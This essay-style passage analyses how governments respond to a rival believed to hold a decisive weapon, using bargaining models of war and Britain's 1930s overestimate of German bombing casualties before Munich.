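# Beliefs about a rival's decisive capability: appeasement, arms racing and preventive attack

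## Three responses to a rival believed to hold a decisive capability

A decisive capability is a weapon or technology that a government believes could settle a conflict before the losing side could recover or retaliate effectively. In the 1930s, British ministers feared that the German air force could deliver a "knock-out blow", in which massed bombing of cities at the start of a war would force a surrender within days or weeks. Germany could not do this, but the fear still influenced British policy.

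Political scientists treat beliefs of this kind as part of a wider question about how governments behave when the balance of power shifts against them, or seems about to. Fear of a decisive weapon can give a government reasons for three different policies. A government that thinks a rival could ruin it within a week has a reason to give the rival what it wants. It also has a reason to build the same weapon quickly and, if the rival has not finished its own, a reason to attack and destroy it.

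*Appeasement* means making concessions to a rival to avoid war. The word has been pejorative since the Munich agreement of 1938, but bargaining theorists use it neutrally, for concessions that may or may not be worth making. *Racing* means speeding up one's development or arming because of what one believes the rival has or is building.

Attack comes in two forms. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel struck an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, for example, because it feared what Iraq could do once it had nuclear weapons. A *preemptive attack* responds to an attack that the government believes is imminent, as when a general staff learns that enemy crews are loading bombs for a dawn raid and sends its own aircraft against their airfields at midnight. The political scientist Levy, in *Preventive War*, separates the two by motive. The preemptor does not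 want a war but sees no way to avoid it, while the preventer chooses war now over the risk of a war on worse terms later.

Governments can mix these policies, for instance by conceding territory to gain time while they arm. Levy also points out that arming and finding allies can serve the same purpose as preventive war, which is to halt a decline in relative power.

### Five questions inside one belief

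"The rival has a decisive weapon" sounds like a single belief, but a government has to answer at least five questions before it knows how frightened to be:

- Does the rival have the capability, or a programme that will produce it?
- Does the capability work as claimed?
- When will it be ready?
- Would the rival use it, or threaten to?
- How long would the advantage last?

A government can get one of these questions right and another badly wrong. It might count a rival's aircraft correctly but misjudge what their bombs would do to a city. The doubts also compound. If a cabinet puts the chance of the alarming answer at 80 percent on each question, given alarming answers to the ones before, it should put the chance of all five at about 33 percent, though it may feel 80 percent sure of the whole. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) splits foreign governments' possible fear of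 American AI in a similar way and argues that realistic doubt makes those governments easier to reassure.

The literature is most helpful on what favours preventive attack. Levy expects the temptation to grow with the size of the coming shift in power, with its permanence and perhaps with its speed, because a fast shift leaves less time to arm or find allies. It also grows if the government expects the rival to exploit its new strength. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, has a similar list: the rate of decline, the margin of future inferiority and the probability of a future war. These are all expectations about the future, so a preventive attack makes most sense against a capability the rival does not yet have. The attacker must also expect the strike to delay the rival for long enough. Levy notes that the gain may not be worth the risk if the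 rival could rebuild within a few years.

From this one can build a hypothesis for the historical cases to test:

- **Attack** is likeliest when a government believes that the capability will work, that it is close but unfinished, that the rival will exploit it, and that the advantage will last.
- **Concession** is likeliest when the government believes that the capability already exists and works, so that attacking would bring on the very blow it fears, and when the rival's demands look limited. Expecting the advantage to be temporary also helps, since a concession then buys time until the balance recovers. Levy takes Britain's expectation that Germany's advantage would pass as the critical factor behind appeasement in the mid-1930s.
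- **Racing** is likeliest when readiness is far enough off for a government's own programme to matter, or when the government doubts whether the capability exists or works at all. Arming lets it hedge without giving up territory or starting a war.

The claim about racing has the least support. Levy counts arming among the alternatives that weaken the case for attack, but that does not explain when governments choose it.

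### What a false belief costs

A simple model shows how much can depend on the belief. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two sides ever fight. War takes lives and money, so whatever its outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand.

Suppose a rival and a defender dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, the rival wins the whole prize with probability *p* and otherwise gets nothing. The defender loses *c* from fighting and the rival loses *k*, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth *p* − *k* to the rival and 1 − *p* − *c* to the defender.

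Suppose the rival demands a share *x* in exchange for peace. A defender that gives in keeps 1 − *x*, so giving in beats fighting as long as 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *c*, or equivalently, *x* is less than *p* + *c*. The rival prefers any share above *p* − *k* to a war. Fearon calls the interval between *p* − *k* and *p* + *c* the bargaining range. Its width is *c* + *k*, so as long as both sides lose something by fighting, some deals are better for both than war.

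Suppose both costs are 0.1 and the defender believes that the rival's new weapon gives the rival a 0.8 chance of winning. The weapon is actually useless, and the rival's true chance is 0.5.

| | Defender believes *p* = 0.8 | True *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to the defender | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Most the defender should concede | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Least the rival should accept | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The frightened defender will concede up to 0.9 of the prize, while a correctly informed one should refuse any demand above 0.6. The prize and the costs are the same in both columns, so the false belief alone accounts for the difference of 0.3. Because the limit is *p* + *c*, overestimating *p* raises the most the defender will concede by the same amount.

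How much of this the defender loses depends on who makes the offer. In Fearon's version, the rival makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and a rival that knows what the defender believes will ask for the full 0.9. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) instead lets the threatened state make the offer, and it offers just enough to keep the rival from fighting. With the numbers above, the frightened defender would offer 0.7 when 0.4 would have been enough. So even if a frightened government makes the lowest offer it thinks is safe, it gives away more than a well-informed one would yield to an ultimatum.

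The most a government will concede is the sum of the rival's chance of winning and its own cost of war, *c*, and a decisive weapon can raise either one. Ministers who put the rival's chance of winning at 0.5, but expect the war to cost them 0.4 because of what bombs would do to their cities, will also concede up to 0.9. The concession alone does not show whether they feared defeat or the war itself. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what the state stands to gain by winning, so a government that cares little about the disputed territory has a high *c* even if it fears no weapon.

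The example assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, so they value a gamble at its average payoff. Fearon shows that if leaders dislike risk, the range of acceptable deals tends to widen. A government that dislikes risk will then concede more than *p* + *c* to avoid war.

### Why bargaining can still fail

In the example, the false belief prevents a war but leads the defender to concede too much. An error in the other direction can cause a war. Suppose the rival's weapon is real and gives it a 0.8 chance of winning, but the rival has kept the weapon secret and the defender still estimates that chance at 0.5. The rival will accept nothing below 0.7, and the defender will give nothing above 0.6. Their estimates differ by 0.3, as before, but now no deal is acceptable to both.

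The rival has *private information*, meaning facts about its military capabilities or willingness to fight that other states do not have. Both sides would gain from avoiding war, which gives the rival a reason to tell the defender about the weapon. But Fearon argues that states also have incentives to misrepresent what they know. A rival without the weapon would make the same announcement if it earned concessions, so the defender learns nothing from the announcement. The rival could prove its strength by revealing its weapons and plans, but that would help the defender prepare against them. Fearon uses the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate without endangering the plan on which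 its own estimate depended.

Not every wrong estimate comes from private information. On Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. A defender that arrives at 0.8 from evidence that supports 0.5 has misjudged a complex problem, and Fearon classes this as *bounded rationality*, outside his two mechanisms. He suggests that honest misjudgement may turn out to be a more important source of disagreements about power than private information. If private information about military strength often mattered, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude from a rival's firmness that the rival is stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear instance of this.

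Bargaining can also fail when neither side is hiding anything. In a *commitment problem*, both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can hold that side to its word. For a decisive capability, the most important case is a rival that is growing stronger. If the rival's chance of winning a war is 0.5 this year and will be 0.8 next year, when its weapon is ready, it can promise today never to demand more than a 0.6 share of what is in dispute. But both sides know that next year it will be able to demand 0.9 and get it. The defender may then prefer to fight while the odds are still even, if the coming shift is large enough relative to the losses from war. Fearon stresses that the defender need not expect an attack next year to make this choice; it only has to fear the peace terms it would face then. The rival's promise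 looks just as worthless to a defender that wrongly believes the shift is coming.

Preemption is also a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause a war by itself. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

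Fearon also allowed for a third explanation for war, a prize that nobody can divide, though he found it less convincing. Powell argues that this is another commitment problem. The two sides could draw lots for the prize, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. They don't because the loser might not accept the result.

Powell argues more broadly that scholars have relied too heavily on private information. In standard private-information models, a threatened state with full information always prefers buying off its rival to fighting, however much the rival wants. Britain in 1939 fits these models poorly because it became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims. This suggests that a government's belief about whether a rival would use its capability can matter as much as its estimate of *p*.

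In the basic model, the defender can only yield or fight, so arms racing is not an option. Powell adds it by including the military spending a government must sustain every year to keep the peace. If the long-run cost of deterring the rival exceeds the expected cost of a war to remove the threat, the government may prefer war, even though it could continue to deter the rival.

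## How Britain overestimated the German bomber

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British planning for war, tried to estimate the cost of compensating civilians for air raids. Its members assumed that German bombing would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. *The Expected Consequences* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the official history of Britain's wartime social services, describes other departments planning on the same scale. The Home Office expected to bury the dead in mass graves, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of seasoned timber a month.

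German attacks killed 60,595 British civilians in almost six years of war, according to the official table in HyperWar Foundation's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*. Bombs from aircraft killed 51,509 of them, and flying bombs and rockets killed nearly all the rest. The committee had forecast about ten times as many deaths in two months as Britain suffered in the whole war.

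A forecast like this multiplies four estimates: how many bombers the enemy will have, how often they will fly and with what load, how much of that load will land on Britain, and how many people each ton will kill or injure. If each estimate is 50 percent too high, the result is about five times too high. The theory of the knock-out blow also requires the survivors to lose the will to go on, which is hard to put a number on.

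### Counting the bombers

The Air Staff, the RAF's headquarters, was most accurate about the number of German aircraft. In 1937 it predicted that Germany would have 2,520 first-line aircraft by April 1939, including 1,710 bombers, according to Titmuss's *The Expected Attack*. The military historian Williamson Murray writes in *The Easy War* that the Luftwaffe (the German air force) had 1,180 bombers and 366 dive bombers when war began in September 1939. The Air Staff's figure was 45 percent too high, or 11 percent if one counts the dive bombers, which is a respectable result for a two-year forecast of a foreign government's rearmament. The Luftwaffe reached almost exactly the predicted number by April 1940, a year late, when it had 1,726 bombers.

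Hitler also wanted foreigners to get this figure wrong. In March 1935 he told two visiting British ministers, John Simon and Anthony Eden, that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. He was bluffing. Murray's *The Luftwaffe* reports that even in April 1936, the Luftwaffe's staff concluded from a war game that their force was inferior to the French one.

The count misled people more by leaving out how many aircraft and crews were ready for combat. On 1 August 1938 only 49 percent of German bombers were fit to fly. The bomber force had places for 1,409 crews, but only 378 crews were fully operational and another 411 partly so. Murray traces the shortage of working aircraft partly to Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, who rejected advice to devote 20 to 30 percent of production to spare parts. In the autumn of 1938 spare engines in the depots were only 4 or 5 percent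 of the number in service. Göring preferred complete aircraft because he wanted numbers "to impress Hitler and to enable Hitler, in turn, to impress the world". A foreign analyst who counted every airframe correctly would still have overestimated what the force could do, because Göring had put numbers ahead of readiness.

The Germans also staged displays of air power. In mid-August 1938, around the time that half their bombers were out of service, they put on a display for General Joseph Vuillemin, the French Chief of Air Staff. He told his government that the French air force would last barely two weeks against the Luftwaffe. Less than a year earlier, a French military leader had assured the British that "a veritable forest of guns" over the Maginot Line would keep German aircraft out of the land battle. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh also toured German airfields and factories, and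 he came to a view of German strength much like Vuillemin's.

One of these shows misled even Hitler, who might otherwise have known how much of Germany's reputation was bluff. In July 1939 he visited the Luftwaffe's test station at Rechlin, where technical experts led him to think that aircraft still in design and testing were close to production. According to Murray, they wanted a larger share of the defence budget. Göring recalled in 1942 that Hitler "took the most serious decisions on the basis of that display".

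Hitler also used the German bomber's reputation to make direct threats. In March 1939 he told the Czech president, Emil Hácha, that German bombers would leave half of Prague in ruins within two hours unless he submitted, and Hácha signed. The threat may have been real, since Prague was much easier to reach from German airfields than London was and had no ally ready to fight for it.

### From aircraft to tons of bombs

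British estimates of the bomb tonnage an enemy could drop rose for seventeen years. In the 1920s planners considered an attack by France, the only serious military power within range, and from 1934 they considered one by Germany. The last column below applies the casualty rate the Air Staff adopted in 1924, 50 per ton, to every estimate.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Tons a day | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
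|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Lord Balfour, chairing the Committee of Imperial Defence | 75 on London | 3,750 |
| 1924 | Air Staff, for the Air Raid Precautions Committee | 100 on London on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| 1934 | Chief of the Air Staff | up to 150 | 7,500 |
| 1937 | Air Staff | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1939 | Air Ministry | 700 | 35,000 |

In October 1936 the Joint Planning Committee, which drafted war assessments for the Chiefs of Staff, forecast 150,000 casualties within a week, according to Weapons and Warfare. This intermediate estimate implies about 430 tons of bombs a day, at 50 casualties per ton.

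The forecast jumped in 1937, and Titmuss records the calculation. The Air Staff calculated that 1,710 bombers could drop 2,250 tons a day, or 1.3 tons each. Six years earlier, a committee planning the evacuation of London had assumed that 300 aircraft would drop 100 tons, or a third of a ton each. The forecast grew because the planners credited Germany with more aircraft and each aircraft with four times the load.

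The Air Staff then assumed that a third of the bombers would attack France, which left 1,500 tons for Britain. It took off a further 57 percent for British fighters, guns and counter-attacks, bad weather, forced landings and other losses, and arrived at 644 tons. It considered the starting figure of 2,250 tons conservative because it had not allowed for any technical improvement in the meantime. It also suggested that the Germans, because of their supposed love of the "Kolossal", might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours, over 50 percent more than its own estimate of what all German bombers together could deliver in a day.

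In a speech on disarmament on 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, then the second most powerful man in the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through" and that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. He wanted his listeners to see where that would lead if governments put no limits on air warfare.

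Taken literally, Baldwin's sentence means only that some bombers will get past the defences of any city an enemy is determined to bomb. This was reasonable in 1932, before anyone had radar, and it was still true at night in the winter of 1940. But we can't infer from it how many bombs will fall or how many people they will kill, let alone that a bombed country must surrender. Titmuss says Baldwin's words lent authority to the more lurid speculations already in circulation, in which bombers getting through was much the same as bombers winning the war.

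The Germans dropped far fewer tons a day than the Air Staff had predicted. Titmuss's later chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* gives a provisional figure of 71,000 metric tons dropped on the United Kingdom in the whole war, about 57,000 of them by the end of 1941. Even if all 57,000 tons had fallen between September 1940 and May 1941, when most of the heavy raiding took place, the average would have been about 210 tons a day, a third of the 1937 prediction. Piloted aircraft dropped less on London in the whole war than the roughly 10,000 tons that planners had expected in the first fortnight. The most the Germans claimed to have dropped on London in one day was 1,184 tons.

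The comparison understates the Air Staff's error. The Air Staff had assumed that the Luftwaffe would fly from Germany and would have to bomb France at the same time. Instead, the Luftwaffe flew from captured airfields just across the Channel, after France had surrendered, and still dropped only a third of the predicted weight of bombs.

### From tons to casualties

The figure of 50 casualties per ton came from just eighteen German aeroplane raids on London in 1917–18, two by day and sixteen by night. The day raids caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs and the night raids 52. The Air Staff rounded 52 down to 50, assumed that a third of the casualties would die, and proposed using this rate for densely populated areas such as London. Across the whole country, bombs had caused only 16 casualties per ton over the whole First World War.

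Titmuss went back to the night-raid data and found several faults:

- The Air Staff divided 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war put the weight at about 24.5 tons.
- The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter.
- Two raids, by just seventeen aeroplanes, accounted for over 40 percent of the casualties, and a single printing works for 123.

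Using the larger tonnage and leaving out the 158 people whom bombs did not hit gives about 38 casualties per ton. These corrections would have cut the multiplier by roughly a quarter, to about twice the rate that British cities later experienced, so most of the error had other causes.

A more basic problem is that casualties per ton cannot stay constant through a long bombardment, because people leave, die or go to hospital elsewhere, and later bombs fall on a thinner population. The planners nonetheless assumed 50 casualties per ton for all sixty days. Their estimate of 1.8 million casualties equalled a fifth of Greater London's population.

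In late 1938 the Home Office raised the multiplier to 72 casualties per ton, based on a group of raids on Barcelona that March in which 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later it received figures for nearly all of the Spanish war, which showed 730 tons dropped on Barcelona and a rate of 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the interested departments saw the lower rate, or what they made of it.

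The lower rate was correct. In the night raids of 1940–41, each ton of high explosive dropped on a large British city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them slightly. Titmuss sums this up as 15 to 20 casualties per ton. The Home Office had the best available forecast for London on file before the war began.

### Which link carried the error

The forecast of 600,000 dead corresponds to 1.8 million casualties if one casualty in three dies. At 50 casualties per ton, that would require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for sixty days. Each ton would kill 16.7 people.

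By the end of 1941 the Luftwaffe had dropped 57,000 tons of bombs, well over the forecast amount. Titmuss's appendix, *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, lists 23,767 civilians killed in 1940 and 19,918 in 1941, or about 43,700 in all.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Outcome to the end of 1941 | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons dropped | 36,000 | 57,000 | 0.6 |
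| Deaths per ton | 16.7 | 0.77 | 22 |
| Total deaths | 600,000 | 43,700 | 14 |

These figures are rough, because the tonnage is provisional and includes Northern Ireland, while the deaths do not. But no plausible correction would change the pattern that the Germans dropped more bombs than the committee had assumed and killed about a fourteenth as many people. The committee overestimated total deaths because it overestimated deaths per ton, and by an even larger factor.

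That factor of 22 is the product of two smaller factors. The planners expected a ton of bombs to kill almost seventeen people, but in large cities it killed four or five, which accounts for a factor of nearly four. The remaining factor of about six arises because the committee applied a rate from central London to every ton, while many bombs fell on smaller towns, open country or the edges of cities. In effect, the committee assumed that German crews would always find a crowded target, and nobody listed that assumption as a separate step in the estimate.

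A knock-out blow has to be quick, and tonnage matters more when the forecast is judged by deaths per day. The forecast implied 10,000 deaths a day. If all the deaths of 1940 and 1941 had fallen in the nine months of heavy raids, the average would have been 160 a day, about one-sixtieth of the forecast. Bombs fell more slowly than forecast, which accounts for a factor of three in that gap, and each ton killed fewer people, which accounts for the same factor of 22.

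Titmuss thinks that the government's protective measures explain part of the difference between the predicted and actual death rates, along with the year of grace before the bombing started. Casualty rates in London's outermost metropolitan boroughs were about a third of those in the central ones, so moving people even a few miles saved lives. It would be unfair to blame the planners for the whole factor of 22, because their shelters and evacuation schemes helped to produce it.

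The planners did, however, greatly underestimate how many people bombing would make homeless. Each ton of high explosive on a built-up area destroyed ten houses, made another twenty-five temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged eighty more, which was more damage per ton than anyone in government had expected. By June 1941 the raids had made about 2,250,000 people homeless. The planners had worried so much about mass death that they gave little thought to survivors with nowhere to live.

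### From casualties to collapse

The Joint Planning Committee's appreciation of October 1936 predicted 150,000 casualties and a breakdown of internal security, with "angry and frightened mobs of civilians" trying to sabotage RAF aerodromes. Winston Churchill, the best-known critic of the government's defence policy, told the Commons in 1934 that continuous attack would drive at least three or four million Londoners into the countryside.

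Officials had made similar claims since 1924, when the first committee on air raid precautions concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. Its evidence included reports from the winter of 1917–18, when more than 100,000 Londoners a night took shelter in underground stations because of perhaps half a dozen slow aircraft. Going underground is sensible during an air raid, particularly in a city that has built no shelters, so those reports are not clear evidence of panic.

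By the late 1930s the government was preparing to control its own population. In 1937 and 1938 the London police asked for some 17,000 regular troops, on top of 20,000 reserve constables, to manage the expected exodus and prevent panic at stations. In 1938 a group of eminent London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, this would have meant three or four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found almost no sign that the fear of collapse was based on anything more than instinct.

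The predicted collapse did not happen. According to a review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950), officials had to cajole people into leaving the cities, and psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted when the bombing began. People rescued from ruined houses asked first for their false teeth.

Beliefs about morale seem to have depended on national pride as much as evidence. Hugh Trenchard, Chief of the Air Staff through the 1920s, told his officers in 1923 that in a bombing duel the French "would probably squeal before we did". In 1933 Robert Knauss, an airline official whose study reached the new German air ministry, argued that a Nazi society would endure bombing better than the divided societies of Britain and France. British civil planners were unusual in fearing that their own people would crack first.

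In the winter of 1940–41, Londoners endured at most a third of the predicted tonnage of bombs and a fraction of the predicted deaths, and they had had an extra year to prepare. The planners' assumption that mass casualties would lead to surrender therefore went largely untested. Titmuss concedes that morale might not have held so well if the attack had come at once and at full weight.

### What the Luftwaffe was for

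British planners also made assumptions about German intentions. The Joint Planning Committee said it was "convinced" that Germany would seek a rapid victory and begin with knock-out blows. It thought the whole German bomber force might concentrate on Britain from the first day.

Germany had no such plan. In August 1938 a staff officer in the Second Air Fleet, the command responsible for operations against Britain, judged that its attacks would amount to pinpricks. In late September, at the height of the crisis over Czechoslovakia, the fleet's commander, General Hellmuth Felmy, told the high command that with the means he had, "a war of destruction against England seemed to be excluded". In May 1939 he expected that no air division would be fully ready to attack Britain that summer, doubted that the Luftwaffe could achieve more than a limited success even in 1940, and called the preparations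 totally inadequate.

Geography largely explains why the Luftwaffe put supporting the army ahead of bombing cities. Germany had land frontiers with likely enemies, and bombing London would have been little use while a French or Polish army overran the Rhineland or Silesia. In the 1938 plan to invade Czechoslovakia, the Luftwaffe was to destroy the Czech air force, disrupt the movement of reserves and support the army before it attacked the population. Even after war broke out, Hitler's directive of October 1939 said that Germany first had to win the Low Countries and northern France as a base for the air and sea war against England.

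Murray argues that the Luftwaffe was more than an army-support force and that the British did not misread it completely. Most of its leaders, he argues, believed in strategic bombing much as their British and American counterparts did. Knauss proposed a fleet of 400 four-engined bombers to deter Poland and France while Germany rearmed, and he later ran the air war college, where nearly all the lectures dealt with strategic bombing. But in 1933 the German aircraft industry could barely produce 1,000 aircraft of any kind, most of them trainers. In 1936 the air ministry cancelled two four-engined bombers because German industry could not supply suitable engines. Germany also lacked the fuel, metals and foreign currency for a large heavy-bomber force.

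By Murray's account, the British Air Staff was right that many German airmen hoped to win a war by bombing cities, but wrong about what they had been able to build and how high a priority they gave to attacking Britain. An analyst who read the German military journals, which were full of discussion of strategic bombing, could have been more mistaken than one who looked only at fuel stocks and engine factories.

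The Germans then treated Britain's fear of an imagined capability as evidence that the capability might work. In his May 1939 review, Felmy called his preparations inadequate but suggested that a massive attack on London might still break British resistance. He based this on the panic in London during the crisis of the previous September, when the British dug trenches and handed out gas masks, and not on any new aircraft. The Luftwaffe's intelligence section also argued in May that panic over air attack had contributed to Germany's diplomatic victory at Munich.

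### Why the belief lasted

British officers attributed to Germany a plan close to their own. In March 1924 the Air Staff considered whether bombers should first fight the enemy's air force for control of the air or attack the enemy's cities from the opening day, to win by the effect on morale. It conceded that military history seemed to favour the first method but chose the second, according to Murray's *The Prewar Development of British and American Doctrine and Airpower*. Trenchard told his fellow chiefs in 1928 that an air force could defeat a nation without first defeating its armed forces. Officers who had taught this for a decade would naturally expect a competent enemy to have reached the same conclusion.

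RAF officers also had an institution to protect. The RAF was a young service with little money, and the army and navy both wanted their aircraft back. It justified its independence largely by arguing that bombers could decide a war on their own. An officer who doubted that German bombers could break London would have undermined that argument. In February 1937 the Air Staff reported that a German offensive in 1939 would do ten times the damage of one in 1937. Lord Chatfield, the head of the navy, was the only Chief of Staff to question the forecast. He did so partly on logical grounds, since the government was spending heavily on air defence and the forecast gave that spending almost no effect.

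None of this proves that senior airmen acted in bad faith. They built their own force around the same theory, which makes it unlikely that they invented it to frighten the Treasury. More likely, the theory suited them and they had little reason to test it.

The bombing tests that the RAF did run should have worried its leaders. In 1937 it parked thirty obsolete aircraft inside a circle 1,000 yards across and bombed them for a week, from high and low level, with nobody firing back. The bombers destroyed two, damaged eleven beyond repair, did lesser damage to six and missed the other eleven. In May 1938 the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff admitted that accuracy in the previous year's home defence exercise had been "very poor indeed", probably because crews had failed to identify their targets.

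By 1939 the Air Ministry assumed that a German squadron of twenty-seven aircraft could drop 40 tons of bombs from 20,000 feet into a square with quarter-mile sides. British crews could not bomb that precisely. But in March 1939 Albert Kesselring, a former Luftwaffe chief of staff, doubted that an average German crew could hit its target with any accuracy at night or in bad weather.

Nobody could test the bombing of a whole city, but smaller experiments were possible. The government declined to pay for research on high-explosive bombs, so in the mid-1930s it knew little about their effects. The Joint Planning Committee conceded in 1938 that the details of air attack were "almost a matter for conjecture". In June 1940 two scientists, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, used new data to forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry, and a later government publication claimed that the real raid had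 confirmed their forecast exactly. Titmuss points out that the raid involved 330 bombers and half as many bombs as they had assumed. If the damage did match the forecast, at least one other number in their calculation must have been wrong by enough to offset their overestimate of the raid's size.

Inside the government, each department took its figures from another. The Air Staff supplied the strength of the enemy and of British defences, while a separate intelligence centre estimated German aircraft production. The Ministry of Health used the results to calculate how many hospital beds were needed. It had no standing to dispute the Air Staff's numbers, even when they implied between 1 million and 2.8 million beds. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the multiplier of 50 had come from. The people who first produced such figures understood how speculative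 they were, but committees tended to drop the caveats as they passed the numbers on. A Cabinet ban kept most of the planning secret until after Munich, so outsiders who might have spotted the weak numbers never saw them.

The Spanish Civil War offered the nearest thing to real evidence. Armstrong's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes two joint intelligence committees through which the British armed forces studied the air war there between 1937 and 1939. But civil planners received patchy information and made most use of the worst cases, such as the March 1938 raids on Barcelona. Until November 1938 the Home Office had no regular arrangement for sending Spanish reports to the Ministry of Health. British specialists had cited Spain to support their warnings of mass breakdown, but in May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the ministry that the war had brought no marked rise in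 acute mental illness and that hysteria was very rare.

Madrid was the most telling case. After Franco's troops failed to break into the city in November 1936, his forces bombed and shelled its residential districts to destroy civilian morale. Airminded's *Spain and the aeroplane* (2006), drawing on the historian Antony Beevor, describes this as the first attempt at something like a knock-out blow. Madrid held out until March 1939. Franco's bomber force was tiny compared with the one planners expected Germany to have, so a believer in the knock-out blow could discount Madrid's survival. The same reasoning made the belief hard to refute, since believers could say that any city that survived had not yet been attacked heavily enough.

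German observers drew opposite conclusions from the bombing in Spain. One Luftwaffe report concluded that repeated raids, even by small units, had lowered morale in the towns they hit. A German naval officer who visited in 1938 came away with the impression that bombing women and children strengthened resistance.

### The case for the planners

Titmuss defends the officials whose figures he criticizes. They faced a weapon that no one had used on this scale and had a duty to prepare for the worst it might do. They could not know that Germany would wait a year before attacking London, or that the bombs would fall so sparsely when it did. Leaving injured people to die for lack of hospital beds is much worse than wasting money on empty ones, so it makes sense for a health ministry to plan for more casualties than it expects.

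The need to plan for the worst is a good argument for the hospital beds and the evacuation trains, but a weaker one for the particular numbers. It did not justify keeping a multiplier whose origins nobody remembered, or applying a rate from central London to every ton of bombs. It also did not excuse the failure to study what high explosive does to houses. A cautious planner who studied this would have found a danger that the government had underestimated.

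The argument is weakest when a cabinet uses the same figures to decide whether to risk war. A worst case is a sensible basis for stockpiling bandages because the stockpile costs little if the attack never comes. Conceding territory is itself a serious loss, so overstating the threat is no longer a safe mistake. In the bargaining model above, an inflated casualty forecast and an exaggerated fear of collapse both raise the maximum a defender will concede. Ministers deciding whether to risk war needed to know the most likely outcome as well as the worst, but Whitehall's forecasting had been set up to estimate the worst.

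## From fear of air attack to concession, 1938–1939

In September 1938 British ministers had to decide whether to risk a war in which, by their own officials' estimates, German bombers might kill 600,000 people. Hitler had taken over Austria in March and now demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where most of its three million German speakers lived. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia. Britain had none, but its ministers doubted that they could stand by while Germany defeated France. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister since May 1937, chose to concede the territory. Six months later his government promised to defend Poland, and in September 1939 it went to war to keep that promise.

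History Today's *The Spectre of the Bomber* lists "simple fear" of bombing among the important causes of the concession. A. J. P. Taylor, whose 1961 book on the origins of the war began a long reassessment of Chamberlain, disagreed. According to Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement*, Taylor thought Chamberlain cared about the rights of German speakers in Czechoslovakia and was not moved by military weakness or fear of air attack.

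### Two weeks in September

In the earlier *Sir Horace Wilson and Appeasement*, Peden reconstructs the negotiations from Cabinet records and the papers of Wilson, Chamberlain's confidential adviser. On 15 September Chamberlain flew to Berchtesgaden and told Hitler that he personally had no objection in principle to separating the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia. The Cabinet accepted the principle two days later. British and French ministers then drew up a plan to transfer the German-majority districts, and the Czechs agreed after two days of pressure from both governments.

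When Chamberlain returned to Germany on 22 September to meet Hitler at Godesberg, Hitler rejected the plan and insisted that German troops occupy the Sudetenland on 1 October. Chamberlain was inclined to accept, but on 25 September the Cabinet declined to press these terms on the Czechs. Wilson took a warning to Berlin that Britain would feel obliged to support France if French forces began fighting Germany, and the government mobilized the fleet. Hitler then invited Chamberlain to a conference at Munich with the French and Italian leaders, but not the Czechs. The four men agreed that German troops would move in over ten days instead of all at once. On the flight home, William Strang, a Foreign Office official, listed the other improvements on the Godesberg terms for Chamberlain. He later recalled that the list was surprisingly long but that the changes proved worthless.

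The Cabinet had therefore given up the territory in principle by 17 September and spent the rest of the month on how Germany would take it. Most of the visible panic came later. On 28 September the Timaru Herald's *Airmen Called to Colours* (1938) reported that parents had lists of the two days' food and clothing each child should carry. Airminded's *Thursday, 29 September 1938* reproduces press photographs of trench-digging at Blackpool and of a heap of sand and gravel for a shelter outside Charing Cross station. A columnist in the same newspaper joked about a "sudden revival of interest in country homes". Officials were also handing out gas masks. The panic helps explain the relief that greeted the Munich agreement, but most of it came too late to explain what Chamberlain had said to Hitler two weeks before.

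### The bomber in the government's own reasoning

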